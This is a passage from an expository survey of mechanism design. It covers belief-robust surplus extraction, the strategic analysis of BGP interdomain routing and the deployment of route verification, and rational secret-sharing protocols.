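Designers usually know something about bidders' beliefs, but not exactly what they are. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021) study this intermediate case in *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*. They give each type a set of possible beliefs and require truthful reporting to be best under all of them. In their main example, the set contains every mixture that puts weight 1 − ε on an assumed belief and weight ε on any belief. At ε = 0 this is the standard Bayesian model, and at ε = 1 the set contains every possible belief.

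Lopomo and colleagues prove that, with a continuum of types, any ε above zero, however small, generally has the same effect as total ignorance. If a higher type also never has a lower chance of winning, the mechanism must be ex post truthful.

Neighbouring types share many beliefs. Under each shared belief, the requirement that types report truthfully determines how much more one type must pay on average than its neighbour, given their chances of winning. If this average only has to be correct under one belief, the designer can shift payments between states of the world without changing it, which is how side bets work. But when it has to be correct under a rich enough set of beliefs, the payments have to be correct in every state.

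With finitely many types, neighbouring types can be far enough apart that their sets of beliefs do not overlap. For example, a bidder with value 6 who assigns a probability between 0.7 and 0.8 to a rival having value 6 is easy to distinguish from a bidder with value 10 who assigns it a probability between 0.2 and 0.3. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) finds that variants of Cremer and McLean's mechanisms still extract the full surplus in such cases if the uncertainty is small enough. The dramatic effect of a tiny ε therefore arises partly because the types form a continuum, though finitely many closely spaced types would require enormous bets.

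Lopomo and colleagues report that Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu used the same ε model in 2012 and found that implementation with multidimensional signals is generically impossible in that model too.

Mariann Ollár and Antonio Penta avoid these results by assuming that the designer knows a particular fact about bidders' beliefs, such as the average signal each bidder expects its rival to have. If every bidder expects 0.5, a payment proportional to the difference between the rival's signal and 0.5 has an expected value of zero for each of them, however much their beliefs differ otherwise. If the designer is right about this average, it can add such payments to a mechanism and vary their size with the bidder's own report, which an ex post truthful mechanism would not allow.

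## Internet routing between networks with private preferences

The mechanisms in the last two sections use payments to make honesty worthwhile. The networks that make up the Internet choose routes together without a designer who could charge them, and their preferences are private. In *Interdomain routing and games*, Levin, Schapira and Zohar (2008) ask whether a network still does best by following the common protocol, whatever the other networks prefer.

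### The Border Gateway Protocol

The Internet consists of more than 75,000 networks, run by Internet providers, universities and companies. Most pairs of networks have no direct link, so traffic usually crosses several others. Networks find paths with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces its own addresses to its neighbours. A neighbour that uses this route adds itself to the path and announces the longer path to its own neighbours, which can do the same. A network that receives several routes to the same destination picks one and announces only that one. It ignores any route that already contains itself, which prevents loops.

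The chosen route need not be the shortest. *BGP topics from IETF 126* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for Internet addresses, lists nine criteria that routers apply in order. The first is "local preference", a number each network sets as it likes, and path length comes third. A network can therefore favour a route because it is cheap or fast, or because it avoids a competitor. *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies* (Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues, 2023) notes that networks keep their routing policies secret, often under non-disclosure agreements. In a game-theoretic model, a network's ranking of routes is its type.

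### Two routing games

In the model of Levin and colleagues, the players are *n* networks that all need a route to one destination, *d*. One destination is enough because BGP computes routes to each destination separately. The type of network *i* is a function $v_i$ that gives a value to every conceivable route from *i* to *d*, including routes that don't exist, since a network does not know the map of the Internet. The function never gives the same value to two routes that start with different neighbours.

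The simpler of the two games lasts one round and has no private information. Each network *i* chooses one neighbour to pass its traffic to. If the networks' choices carry its traffic to *d* along a route *R*, its payoff is $v_i(R)$, and otherwise it is zero. A pure Nash equilibrium is a stable set of routes, in which no network would rather join a route that another neighbour is using.

The second game, the convergence game, adds private types, delays and an unlimited number of rounds. A scheduler decides who acts in each round and when messages arrive, and it can delay a network or a message for any finite time. When a network acts, it reads its messages, chooses a neighbour and announces routes, and it may tell different neighbours different things. Its payoff is the value of the route on which its traffic finally settles, or zero if the traffic never settles.

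A network that follows BGP in this game plays best replies. It looks at the latest announcements, picks the route it ranks highest and announces that route to its neighbours. To do this, it uses its own type and the messages it has received, but no probabilities.

### Dispute wheels

Best replies may never settle. Suppose that networks 1, 2 and 3 all have links to *d* and to one another. Each would most like to go through the next network and from there straight to *d*:

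- 1 prefers the route 1–2–*d* to 1–*d*;
- 2 prefers 2–3–*d* to 2–*d*;
- 3 prefers 3–1–*d* to 3–*d*.

All three networks dislike longer routes. If 1 uses its direct link, 3 goes through 1, so 2 has to use its direct link, and then 1 wants to go through 2. But once 1 goes through 2, 3 has to use its direct link, so 2 switches to the route through 3, and 1 returns to its direct link. The networks repeat this cycle forever because the one-round game has no pure equilibrium.

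Timothy Griffin, Bruce Shepherd and Gordon Wilfong call this pattern a dispute wheel. Picture *d* at the hub and some networks $u_0,\dots,u_{k-1}$ on the rim. Each network $u_i$ has a spoke, which is a route $Q_i$ to the hub, and a stretch of rim $R_i$ that leads to the next network. The spokes and the stretches of rim may pass through other networks. The arrangement is a dispute wheel if every network on the rim likes going round to the next one and taking that one's spoke at least as much as taking its own:

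$$v_{u_i}(Q_i)\;\le\;v_{u_i}(R_i\,Q_{i+1}).$$

Even with only two networks, if network 1 prefers to route through network 2 and network 2 prefers to route through network 1, there are two stable outcomes, and the networks can keep switching routes if they always act at the same moment.

Griffin and colleagues proved that if there is no dispute wheel, exactly one stable set of routes exists, and best replies reach it whatever the order of moves and messages. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In general, there is no known efficient way to tell whether a stable set of routes exists. Levin and colleagues add that if preferences are private, the amount of information networks must exchange to find out grows exponentially with the number of networks.

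Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford described a commercial pattern that rules out dispute wheels. In their model, two neighbouring networks are either customer and provider, in which case the customer pays for its connection, or peers, which exchange their customers' traffic for free. The pattern has three conditions:

- No network is indirectly its own provider.
- Every network prefers routes through customers to routes through peers, and routes through peers to routes through providers.
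- A network announces routes that it learned from peers or providers only to its customers.

The three networks above cannot meet all of these conditions. If *d* is a customer of all three, network 1 can prefer the route through 2 only if 2 is also its customer. By the same reasoning, 3 is a customer of 2 and 1 is a customer of 3, so each network is indirectly its own provider. If *d* is instead a peer or provider of one of them, say 2, then 2 may announce its direct route to 1 only if 1 is its customer. The route through 2 is then a provider route for 1, and 1 can prefer it to its direct route only if *d* is also its provider. So 1 may announce its direct route to 3 only if 3 is its customer. By the same reasoning, 2 is a customer of 3, and each network is again indirectly its own provider.

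### A lie that pays

Levin and colleagues prove that following BGP is not an ex post equilibrium, even without a dispute wheel. Their example has three networks, 1, 2 and *m*, all linked to one another, but only 1 and 2 have a link to *d*. Each network's two favourite routes are as follows, and it rates all others very low.

| Network | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2–*d* | 1–*d* |
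| 2 | 2–*m*–*d* | 2–*d* |
| *m* | *m*–1–*d* | *m*–1–2–*d* |

If everyone follows BGP, network 2 uses its direct link, because *m* has no link to *d* and cannot offer 2 its favourite route. Network 1 then gets its first choice, and *m* gets a less preferred route, *m*–1–2–*d*.

Now let *m* tell 2 that it has a direct link to *d*. Network 2 believes this and sends its traffic to *m*. Network 1 now hears only of the route 1–2–*m*–*d*, which it rates very low, so it switches to its direct link. That gives *m* its first choice, *m*–1–*d*. Both 1 and 2 are worse off, and network 2's traffic goes from *m* to 1 and then to *d*, although 2 thinks *m* sends it straight to *d*.

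These preferences are commercially ordinary. They fit the Gao–Rexford pattern if, for example, *d* is a customer of 1 and 2, 2 is a customer of 1, and *m* is a customer of 1 and 2.

*The Strategic Justification for BGP* (Levin, Schapira and Zohar, 2007), an earlier version of the work, argues that such lies are difficult in practice because the liar has to know the map and the others' preferences, and has to stop the others from tracing where their traffic goes. This may help to explain why BGP works as well as it does. In the model, however, *m* does not need this knowledge. Only the final route counts, so *m* can try the lie, see how 1 reacts and withdraw it if the result is no better. Best replies then lead everyone back to the original routes.

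### Honest routing with route verification

Under route verification, a network can check whether a route that a neighbour announces is available to that neighbour, and ignores the announcement if it is not. Levin and colleagues prove that, with route verification and no dispute wheel, following BGP is an ex post equilibrium from the start of the game and from any later point.

Verification rules out only one kind of deceit, so a network can still misrepresent its preferences, hide routes, contradict itself, or announce one available route while using another. The theorem is that none of these tactics gets it a better route if the other networks follow BGP.

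Let *T* be the stable set of routes that honest play reaches, and suppose that *m* can gain by deviating, which leads to a different set of routes, *M*. Since *m* prefers its route in *M* but did not take it in *T*, that route was not available in *T*. Some network along it must therefore choose differently in the two outcomes. Let $r_1$ be the network nearest to *d* that does so. Every network after $r_1$ on this route chooses the same way in both outcomes, so $r_1$ could have taken its *M* route in *T*. It chose another, so it prefers its *T* route.

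The same reasoning applies in the other direction. In *M*, $r_1$ does not use the *T* route that it prefers, so some network along that route must choose differently in *M*. The nearest such network to *d*, $r_2$, could have had its *T* route in *M* and therefore prefers its *M* route. Repeating the argument gives a sequence of networks, each of which prefers a route through the next one to an alternative of its own. There are finitely many networks, so the sequence eventually repeats one. The resulting loop is a dispute wheel, which contradicts the assumption that there is none.

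Verification matters when the sequence returns to *m* because of a false announcement. The network before *m* then believes its traffic takes a route that *m* does not use. To complete the wheel, this route must serve as *m*'s spoke. If the route passed verification, it exists and was also available to *m* in *T*. Since *m* did not choose it there, *m* likes it no better than its *T* route and less than its *M* route, which completes the wheel. Without verification, the route may not exist, and then there is no contradiction.

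This happens in the example, where the sequence runs from *m* to 1 to 2 and back to *m*. If *m* really had a link to *d*, the three networks would form the same dispute wheel as networks 1, 2 and 3 earlier, and *m* supplies the missing spoke by lying about that link.

The theorem also extends to groups of any size. With verification and no dispute wheel, no group of networks can deviate in a way that helps one member without hurting another. According to the 2007 version, this requires a stronger kind of verification, because colluding neighbours could sign messages for one another without outsiders noticing. For the group of all networks, the theorem means that no other set of routes would be better for some network and worse for none. The total value can still be poor. Even under the Gao–Rexford pattern, no efficient procedure can guarantee much more than 1/*n* of the best possible total,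 unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

### What the equilibrium relies on

A network that follows BGP does not need to estimate other networks' types, the delays or the map, because its action depends on its own ranking and its neighbours' announcements. Since the action varies with the type, a network's choices also reveal something about its ranking. *Investigating Interdomain Routing Policies in the Wild* (Anwar, Niaz and colleagues, 2015) used this to study real networks. The researchers announced their own addresses, observed which neighbour a network routed through, and then added that neighbour to the announced path. The neighbour rejected the route as a loop, which revealed the network's next choice. With 188 such announcements, they could study the preferences of 360 networks.

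The equilibrium relies on the other networks following BGP, so following BGP is not a dominant strategy. For example, a neighbour might announce a genuine route and then drop the traffic, and a network that chose this route would have done better with another.

The theorem also relies on a joint restriction on all the networks' preferences. Network 1 can safely prefer going through network 2 as long as other networks' preferences do not complete the wheel. The theorem therefore covers every prior that gives zero probability to combinations of types that form a wheel. Networks cannot check this condition themselves when preferences are secret. The Gao–Rexford pattern makes the condition easier to meet because, as long as the contracts contain no cycle, each network only has to follow the rules for ranking and announcing its own routes.

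Some such restriction is unavoidable without payments. The 2007 version considers protocols that select a set of routes for every possible combination of preferences and have at least three possible outcomes. If following such a protocol is an ex post equilibrium, one particular network always gets its favourite route. The proof treats the networks as voters and the sets of routes as candidates, then applies a classic theorem about voting. The result does not apply to BGP, which does not settle on routes for every combination of preferences. Earlier researchers had designed protocols that paid networks for carrying traffic, but networks do not pay one another in this way. Joan Feigenbaum, Vijay Ramachandran and Michael Schapira proved that a protocol with such payments, based on BGP, gives networks no reason to deviate under the Gao–Rexford pattern if neighbours also never disagree about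 which of two routes is better. Feigenbaum, Schapira and Scott Shenker later observed that BGP needs no payments under these conditions. However, the Gao–Rexford pattern does not guarantee that neighbours agree.

The assumption about payoffs is harder to defend, because a network in the model cares only about the route its own traffic takes, whereas real providers earn money by carrying other networks' traffic. Lutu (2010) gives an example in which route verification alone is not enough when networks gain from attracting traffic. Suppose a provider has a cheap route and a fast one. It can announce the fast route to win a customer's traffic, then send that traffic along the cheap one. The announcement passes verification because the fast route is available.

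Networks manipulate BGP to influence traffic. Every announcement carries a label called ORIGIN, which describes how the route first entered BGP, and routers use it as the fourth criterion for choosing between routes. The standard forbids later networks to change it, but according to Cloudflare's *BGP Role model*, transit providers seeking traffic advantages rewrite it on nearly 70 per cent of paths. If every provider rewrote it the same way, none would gain an advantage.

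### How much networks can verify today

Networks can use three kinds of check, which differ in how closely they meet the theorem's assumption. Network 2 could have used them as follows when *m* claimed a link to *d*.

| Check | What it establishes | Does it expose *m*? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route origin validation | The network at the end of the path may announce these addresses | No | Records cover over 60% of IPv4 routes |
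| ASPA | The steps of the path agree with signed lists of providers | Yes, if *d* has published its list | A few thousand records |
| BGPsec | Every network on the path passed the route on to the next | Yes, if the networks involved use it | None in production in May 2025 |

Route origin validation relies on signed records that state which network may announce a block of addresses. It doesn't help here because *m* names the right destination and lies only about the link. The check is also far from universal. *Information Asymmetry and Deployment Gaps in RPKI-based Route Origin Validation* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 70 per cent of Internet traffic goes to addresses with such records, but thousands of routes that contradict the records persist in the global routing table.

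Publishing a record protects nobody unless other networks reject routes that contradict it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RScope*, measured how many do. They announced their own addresses, published a record that assigned these addresses to a different network, and checked which networks could no longer reach them. Of 21,827 networks, 2,942 (about 13 per cent) lost the route. Only 1,127 of these filtered it themselves, and the others relied on a network upstream. These shares understate the benefit, since a large provider that filters can protect hundreds of smaller networks.

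Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) comes closer to route verification. Each network signs a list of its providers. In the example, *d* would list 1 and 2. When *m*, a customer of 2, claims a direct route to *d*, it is in effect claiming to be a provider of *d*. Network 2 finds that *m* is not on the list and rejects the route. If *d* has published no list, the result is "unknown", and *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the route like a valid one.

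ASPA checks whether a path is plausible, while the theorem requires that the route be available to the neighbour that announces it. A network can therefore falsely announce a path made up of real business relationships, even if nobody offered it that route. APNIC (2026) describes an attacker who inserts a real provider into a forged path. This works only if the next network on the path has not published a list of its providers, and it makes the path longer and so less attractive. Azimov and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can deceive its own customers without detection, but they expect contracts to deter this. ASPA also does not detect changes to repeated entries. Networks often list themselves several times to make a route look longer and discourage its use, and a network further along can remove the repeats. More than a quarter of the paths in one large collection contain such repeats.

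ASPA is new. According to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026), the number of networks with a published list rose from 87 at the end of 2024 to 556 a year later, still less than 1 per cent of all networks. In July 2026 there were records in the low thousands, and few routers could check them. In August the specification had working-group consensus at the Internet Engineering Task Force but was not yet an Internet standard.

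BGPsec is the closest match to the theorem. Each network signs the announcement along with the name of the network receiving it, so *m* would need a signed announcement from *d* that *d* never sent. But a router that doesn't support BGPsec discards the signatures, so one such network on a path can break the chain of signatures. Early adopters therefore gain little, and their routers must do extra computation. APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025) found no hardware router that supported it, eight years after it became a standard.

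### Do real networks fit the Gao–Rexford pattern?

Most routing decisions fit the pattern, but fewer do than in 2003. That year, Feng Wang and Lixin Gao found that networks' local preferences agreed with it in over 99 per cent of cases on average. Kastanakis and colleagues repeated the study twenty years later and found 83 per cent agreement, according to a presentation of *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies*. Agreement was above 90 per cent for routes through customers and providers but only 59 per cent for routes through peers. Peer links grew from 19 per cent of known links between networks in 2003 to 69 per cent in 2023, as large content companies built direct connections to the networks that serve their users.

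Anwar and colleagues sent 28,051 probes from 633 networks to the servers of 14 large content providers and compared each routing decision they observed with the model's prediction. The two matched in 64.7 per cent of cases. However, the test also required networks to choose the shortest of the routes that the pattern allows, which the theorem does not. A network that takes a longer route through a customer fails the test but still fits the pattern. Only 8.3 per cent of decisions chose a route that was neither of the preferred kind nor the shortest. Part of the mismatch may also come from errors in the data, since researchers have to infer which networks are customers of which.

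A network that departs from the pattern does not necessarily create a dispute wheel, because a wheel also depends on other networks' preferences. For example, if a network ranks one peer above a customer, routing can still settle, and the theorem still applies. But the Gao–Rexford guarantee no longer covers that network, and because preferences are secret, nobody can check directly whether a wheel exists.

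## Sharing a secret among parties whose gains are unknown

In Levin and colleagues' model of routing, a network cares only about its own route, but parties that hold pieces of a secret may care a great deal about who else learns it. Two companies that each hold half of a formula both want the whole, and each may want even more to be the only one that has it, with how much more being private information.

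Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley each published in 1979, lets a dealer split a secret into shares for *n* parties. Any *t* parties can reconstruct the secret by pooling their shares, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. In Shamir's scheme, the secret is the value of a polynomial at zero, and the shares are its values at other points. When there are two parties and both are needed, the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, the dealer picks a slope of 3 at random, and all arithmetic wraps around at 11. The shares are the line's values at 1 and 2, which are 7 + 3 = 10 and 7 + 6 = 13, which wraps around to 2. Together, the two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. A party that holds only the 10 cannot rule out any possible secret, because each one fits that share with exactly one slope.

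### Why a party withholds its share

Cryptographers traditionally divided parties into honest ones, who follow the protocol, and malicious ones, who may do anything. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, assumed instead that every party pursues its own interests. Each party prefers learning the secret to not learning it and, as a second priority, prefers that as few others as possible learn it. With two parties, each has four possible payoffs:

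- *U*⁺ if it alone learns the secret;
- *U* if both learn it;
- *U*⁻ if neither learns it;
- *U*⁻⁻ if only the other learns it.

They rank in that order, although *U*⁻ and *U*⁻⁻ may be equal.

Suppose both parties must send their shares at the same moment. A party that stays silent gets *U*⁺ instead of *U* if the other sends its share, and *U*⁻ instead of *U*⁻⁻ if the other is silent too. This is the follow-or-deviate game with *U*⁺ in place of *T*. Since *U*⁺ is larger than *U*, every party is in the position of type 6, and neither sends its share.

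When more than *t* parties are present, everyone sending can be an equilibrium, because one missing share makes no difference. But a party's share affects the result only when exactly *t* − 1 others send theirs, and in that case silence lets the party learn the secret while those others do not. Silence is therefore never worse than sending and sometimes better, so sending is weakly dominated. Halpern and Teague looked for equilibria that survive the repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies, and proved that if a protocol has a commonly known limit on its length, nobody learns the secret in any such equilibrium. Nobody has a reason to reveal anything in the last round, so nobody has a reason to do so in the round before, and so on back to the start. The same reasoning rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times.

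The parties must therefore be unsure which round will be the last. Halpern and Teague used secret coin tosses to achieve this for three or more parties, and claimed that two parties could not do it at all.

### Rounds that may be fake

The claim about two parties was wrong. Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, noticed that its proof allowed the dealer to hand out only genuine shares, and gave a simple protocol without that restriction. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, found a similar solution independently. Each round of Gordon and Katz's protocol has three steps:

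1. With probability β, the dealer hands out fresh shares of the real secret. Otherwise the dealer hands out shares of a fake value that could not be the secret. In the example above, the secret might always lie between 0 and 9, with 10 as the fake. A single share looks the same in both cases.
2. Both parties send their shares simultaneously.
3. If the result is a possible secret, they stop. If it is a fake, they go on to the next round. If one party was silent, the other never sends anything again.

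A party that stays silent learns the secret alone if the round is real, which has probability β. If the round is fake, it has ended the cooperation and will never learn the secret. (It could still guess, but with many possible secrets a lucky guess is too unlikely to matter.) Sending is therefore best when *U* is at least β*U*⁺ + (1 − β)*U*⁻, that is, when

$$\beta\;\le\;\frac{U-U^-}{U^+-U^-}.$$

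With *U*⁻ = 0, *U* = 1 and *U*⁺ = 100, β can be at most 1/100, and the parties need about 100 rounds on average. The model does not penalize waiting. If each round reduced a party's payoff by even 0.01, 100 rounds would cancel its entire gain.

The dealer does not have to stay for all these rounds. Gordon and Katz show that the parties can produce the fresh shares themselves through secure computation, which uses cryptographic methods to calculate a result jointly while keeping the inputs private. The dealer signs the original shares, so nobody can substitute a false one. Removing the requirement to send shares simultaneously is harder, because if a party could wait to see the other's share before sending its own, both would wait forever.

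### What the designer has to know

Sending is a type-independent best response for every party whose *U*⁺ is within the bound, so the parties need no beliefs about one another's gains. The designer still has to choose β, and this choice determines which types the protocol covers.

Suppose β = 1/100, *U*⁻ and *U*⁻⁻ are both 0, and *U* = 1. A party with *U*⁺ = 150 whose partner will send expects 1.5 from staying silent in the first round and 1 from cooperating, so it stays silent. In 99 cases out of 100 nobody learns the secret, and in the remaining case the silent party learns it alone. If one party in ten has *U*⁺ = 150 and the rest have *U*⁺ = 50, those with 50 still do best to send, but they learn the secret only when they meet each other.

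Asking the parties for their types does not help, because a party can lie. If the party whose *U*⁺ is 150 reports 10, the designer sets β to 1/10, and silence is then worth 15 to that party.

Halpern and Teague acknowledged the problem. They pointed out that the designer needs only a bound, which they thought was reasonable to require in practice, and they asked whether a single mechanism could work for all payoffs. Asharov and Lindell (2009), in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing*, considered even the bound very problematic, because payoffs are not public knowledge and a party may not know its own, let alone anyone else's.

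### Utility independence

Asharov and Lindell call a two-party protocol fair if following it is an equilibrium and both parties then learn the secret, except with negligible probability. The protocol is *U*⁺-independent if, with the other payoffs held fixed, it stays fair for every value of *U*⁺ that keeps the payoffs in their usual order. The definition thus requires an equilibrium that holds for every type, with no upper limit on the types. However, *U*⁺ may grow only polynomially with the security parameter, a number such as the length of a cryptographic key. Otherwise, the prize could be so large that even a minute chance of breaking the cryptography would be worth pursuing.

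Asharov and Lindell's first result is that every *U*⁺-independent protocol for two parties is completely fair, which is an older goal of cryptography. In a completely fair protocol, even a malicious party, who wants only to do damage, cannot learn the secret noticeably more often than the party it cheats. Suppose some malicious strategy gave a party the secret, and the other party nothing, with probability 1/1,000. Because all payoffs in their model are non-negative, a self-interested party whose *U*⁺ was more than 1,000 times *U* would gain more from this strategy than from cooperating. Following the protocol would not be an equilibrium for that type, so the protocol would not be *U*⁺-independent.

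Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties who send messages in turn cannot toss a fair coin if one of them may be malicious. If they had a completely fair way to reveal a secret, they could toss one by using secure computation to create shares of a random bit that neither of them knows, and then revealing the bit. So no *U*⁺-independent protocol exists when the parties send messages one at a time.

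This argument fails if the parties can send messages simultaneously, because they can then easily toss a fair coin. Each party announces a bit, and the result depends on whether the two bits match. Asharov and Lindell counted rounds to cover this case as well.

### A lower bound on the number of rounds

Let β now be

$$\beta=\frac{U-U^{--}}{U^+-U^{--}},$$

or the smaller of the two values if the parties' payoffs differ. Asharov and Lindell prove that, in any fair two-party protocol, the expected number of rounds is greater than

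$$\frac{1}{8\sqrt{\beta}}.$$

They consider a party that follows the protocol up to some round and then goes silent, while the other still sends its message for that round. The silent party is now one message ahead. Suppose this makes it more likely than the other to know the secret, by a margin of more than 2β. It then learns the secret alone with probability above 2β, and even if everything else goes as badly as possible it expects more than

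$$2\beta\,U^+ + (1-2\beta)\,U^{--} = 2U-U^{--},$$

which is more than *U*. Going silent would pay, so in an equilibrium one extra message can give a lead of at most 2β.

Neither party can therefore learn the secret quickly. If the secret is a long random string, both start with practically no chance of knowing it. Each round adds at most 2β to that chance, so after *i* rounds it is at most about 2β*i*. Let *r* be the expected number of rounds. More than half the time, the protocol ends within 2*r* rounds with the parties knowing the secret. The chances of knowing it, added up over the first 2*r* rounds, must therefore come to more than 1/2. But they add up to only about 4β*r*², so *r* must be greater than 1/√(8β). The complete proof also allows for the protocol ending before the round in question, which weakens the constant to the one in the theorem.

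The next table compares this limit with Gordon and Katz's protocol for *U* = 1 and *U*⁻ = *U*⁻⁻ = 0, where the two definitions of β agree.

| *U*⁺ | Largest possible β | Expected rounds, Gordon and Katz | Every two-party protocol needs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/100 | 100 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 12.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 125 |

The minimum expected number of rounds grows only with the square root of *U*⁺, so protocols much faster than Gordon and Katz's may be possible. But because it does grow, no protocol with a fixed expected length can be fair for every value of *U*⁺. A protocol with ten expected rounds, for example, cannot be fair for parties with a *U*⁺ of 6,400 or more.

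### Passing off a false secret

A party might also profit if the other came to believe a wrong secret, for instance because a competitor would embarrass itself by acting on it. Asharov and Lindell call this payoff *U*ᶠ. When parties send messages simultaneously, the known protocols work whatever its value.

It matters when messages travel one at a time. Gillat Kol and Moni Naor designed a protocol for this case in which each party's share is a list of possible secrets. One list is longer than the other, and neither party knows whose. The parties read out their lists entry by entry. When the shorter list runs out, its owner says nothing, and the entry that the other party has just read out is the real secret. But a party can go silent before its list runs out, and the other then takes a fake for the secret. The party that went silent will not learn the secret either. Kol and Naor assumed that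 this would deter parties from going silent early, but it does not if *U*ᶠ is greater than *U*.

Asharov and Lindell prove that no protocol of this kind can be independent of *U*ᶠ. Such a protocol would have to ensure that a party whose partner stopped early would output either the right secret or nothing. Each party could then check, in every round, what it would output if the other stopped now. Once it had an output, it would know the output was correct and could stop. Since the messages alternate, one party would usually reach this point first and be the only one to learn the secret.

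A designer who knows *U*ᶠ can repair the protocol by adding rounds that only the second speaker knows are fake. A party that goes silent in one of these rounds fools nobody, so with enough of them, going silent is no longer worthwhile.

### Three or more parties

The lower bound applies to two parties. With three or more, a designer can ensure that no party is the only one to learn the secret, and then the size of *U*⁺ no longer matters.

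Asharov and Lindell do this for parties with a slightly weaker preference for secrecy. Each wants to be the only one that knows, but once anyone else knows, it does not care how many others do. Take three parties, all of whom are needed. The dealer picks a random string *r* and shares three things: the secret *s*, the string *r*, and a combination of the two that is useless without *r*. All three parties are needed for *s* and for *r*, but any two can recover the combination. The protocol has three phases:

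1. All three reveal *r* by sending their shares of it. If anyone refuses, everyone stops.
2. They send their shares of *s* in turn. Once the first two have sent theirs, the third party knows the secret and may stay silent.
3. The first two use Gordon and Katz's kind of protocol to recover the combination, and with *r* they obtain the secret.

By the third phase neither of the remaining parties can get *U*⁺, because the third party already knows the secret. A party that stays silent gets at most *U* in a real round and *U*⁻ in a fake one. So β can be 1/2 whatever the value of *U*⁺, and this phase takes about two rounds.

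The journal version, *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* (2011), reports the stronger result that a single mechanism for several parties can work for all polynomial payoffs, take a constant expected number of rounds, and withstand coalitions as large as possible. Some limit on coalitions is inevitable because, if each half of the parties acted together and neither half could reconstruct the secret alone, the halves would be in the position of two parties, for whom utility independence is impossible.

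Abraham and colleagues had already given a partial answer in 2006. They call an equilibrium *k*-resilient if no member of a group of up to *k* parties can gain when the group deviates together. When *k* is less than a third of *n*, they give a single mechanism that is *k*-resilient for all payoffs under which no party prefers not to learn the secret. The mechanism takes two rounds on average.

The remaining parties can recover the secret without the coalition. Suppose any three of seven parties can reconstruct the secret, and two of the seven collude. The shares are points on a parabola. If the two colluders send false shares, the other five shares still lie on the right parabola. Any other parabola meets it in at most two points, so it can pass through at most four of the shares sent, two true and two false. The parabola that fits at least five shares is therefore the right one. The colluders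 cannot prevent the others from learning the secret, so they cannot obtain *U*⁺. Some rounds still have to be fake, because otherwise sending a share would be weakly dominated, as it is in Shamir's original scheme.

The drawback is a low threshold. Any three of the seven parties could meet in private and reconstruct the secret without the rest, so the method does not suit a secret that should stay hidden unless nearly everyone agrees to reveal it.

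For coalitions of between a third and half of the parties, the mechanism of Abraham and colleagues again needs a bound on payoffs. The shares carry check codes that expose a false share unless the liar guesses the code. A larger *U*⁺ requires longer codes but not more rounds. With *U* = 1 and *U*⁻ = 0, a *U*⁺ of 1,000,000 requires codes of about 21 bits, while two parties using Gordon and Katz's protocol would need a million rounds. For coalitions of half the parties or more, the number of rounds again depends on the payoffs.

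### Honest parties among rational ones

So far every party has wanted the secret for itself. Abraham and colleagues doubted that this would be true of everyone in a large system, citing measurements of the file-sharing network Gnutella, where nearly 70 per cent of users shared no files and the top 1 per cent of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Those few hosts evidently had unusual preferences, such as taking pleasure in being useful. Abraham and colleagues extended their mechanisms to tolerate some parties with arbitrary payoffs, but the extended mechanisms need more parties in total. Without any bound on payoffs, they need at least four parties to withstand one deviating party, and at least seven to withstand an unpredictable one as well.

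A few unselfish parties can also help. Ong, Parkes and colleagues (2009), in *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority*, suppose that each party is honest with some probability and otherwise rational. An honest party follows the protocol even against its own interest. A party's honesty is part of its private type, so no party knows which of the others are honest.

The protocol has two stages, and parties may wait to see what others send. In the first stage, *t* − 1 parties are supposed to reveal their shares. In the second, the remaining *n* − *t* + 1 parties are supposed to reveal theirs, but only if everyone in the first stage did. If a first-stage party withholds its share, the honest parties in the second stage stay silent, and the withholding party learns nothing. If all first-stage parties reveal their shares, rational parties in the second stage can already work out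 the secret and may stay silent, but everyone still learns it as long as one honest second-stage party reveals its share.

A first-stage party risks helping others learn a secret that it may not learn itself. This happens if no second-stage party is honest. With 100 parties, a threshold of 51 and a probability of 0.1 that any given party is honest, the second stage has 50 parties, and the probability that none is honest is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

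Ong and colleagues assume that a party's payoff is its gain from learning the secret minus a loss for each other party that learns it. Leaving aside forged shares and lucky guesses, they require the gain to be at least 1/(1 − 0.005) times the total loss from everyone else's learning the secret. If *U*⁻ is 0, *U*⁺ can then be up to about 194 times *U*. With a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1, *U*⁺ can be up to about 70,000 times *U*. The protocol takes two rounds in both cases, and the strategies are the same for all payoffs that satisfy the condition.

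The equilibrium is also stronger than an ordinary one. It is a form of trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, so each party's strategy remains best at every point in the game even if the other parties make small mistakes.

The protocol still depends on beliefs about honesty. A rational party doesn't need to know how much the others want the secret, but it has to believe that enough of them are honest. If it thinks each is honest with a probability of only 0.01, the chance of a second stage without honest parties rises to about 0.6, and the protocol covers only types whose *U*⁺ is less than about 1.65 times *U*. The order of the parties also matters, because honest parties in the first stage do not help. Ong and colleagues suggest that the dealer could shuffle the order at random. Their theorem does not cover coalitions. *Rational Secret Sharing with Honest Players over an Asynchronous Channel*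 considers coalitions on a network where messages can take any length of time to arrive, and reports that *k* + 1 honest parties protect against coalitions of up to *k*.

### When the parties supply the inputs

In secret sharing, the dealer signs the shares, so a party can withhold its share but cannot lie about it. Many joint calculations have no dealer. For example, two hospitals might want to compute a statistic from both their databases, with each supplying its own data.

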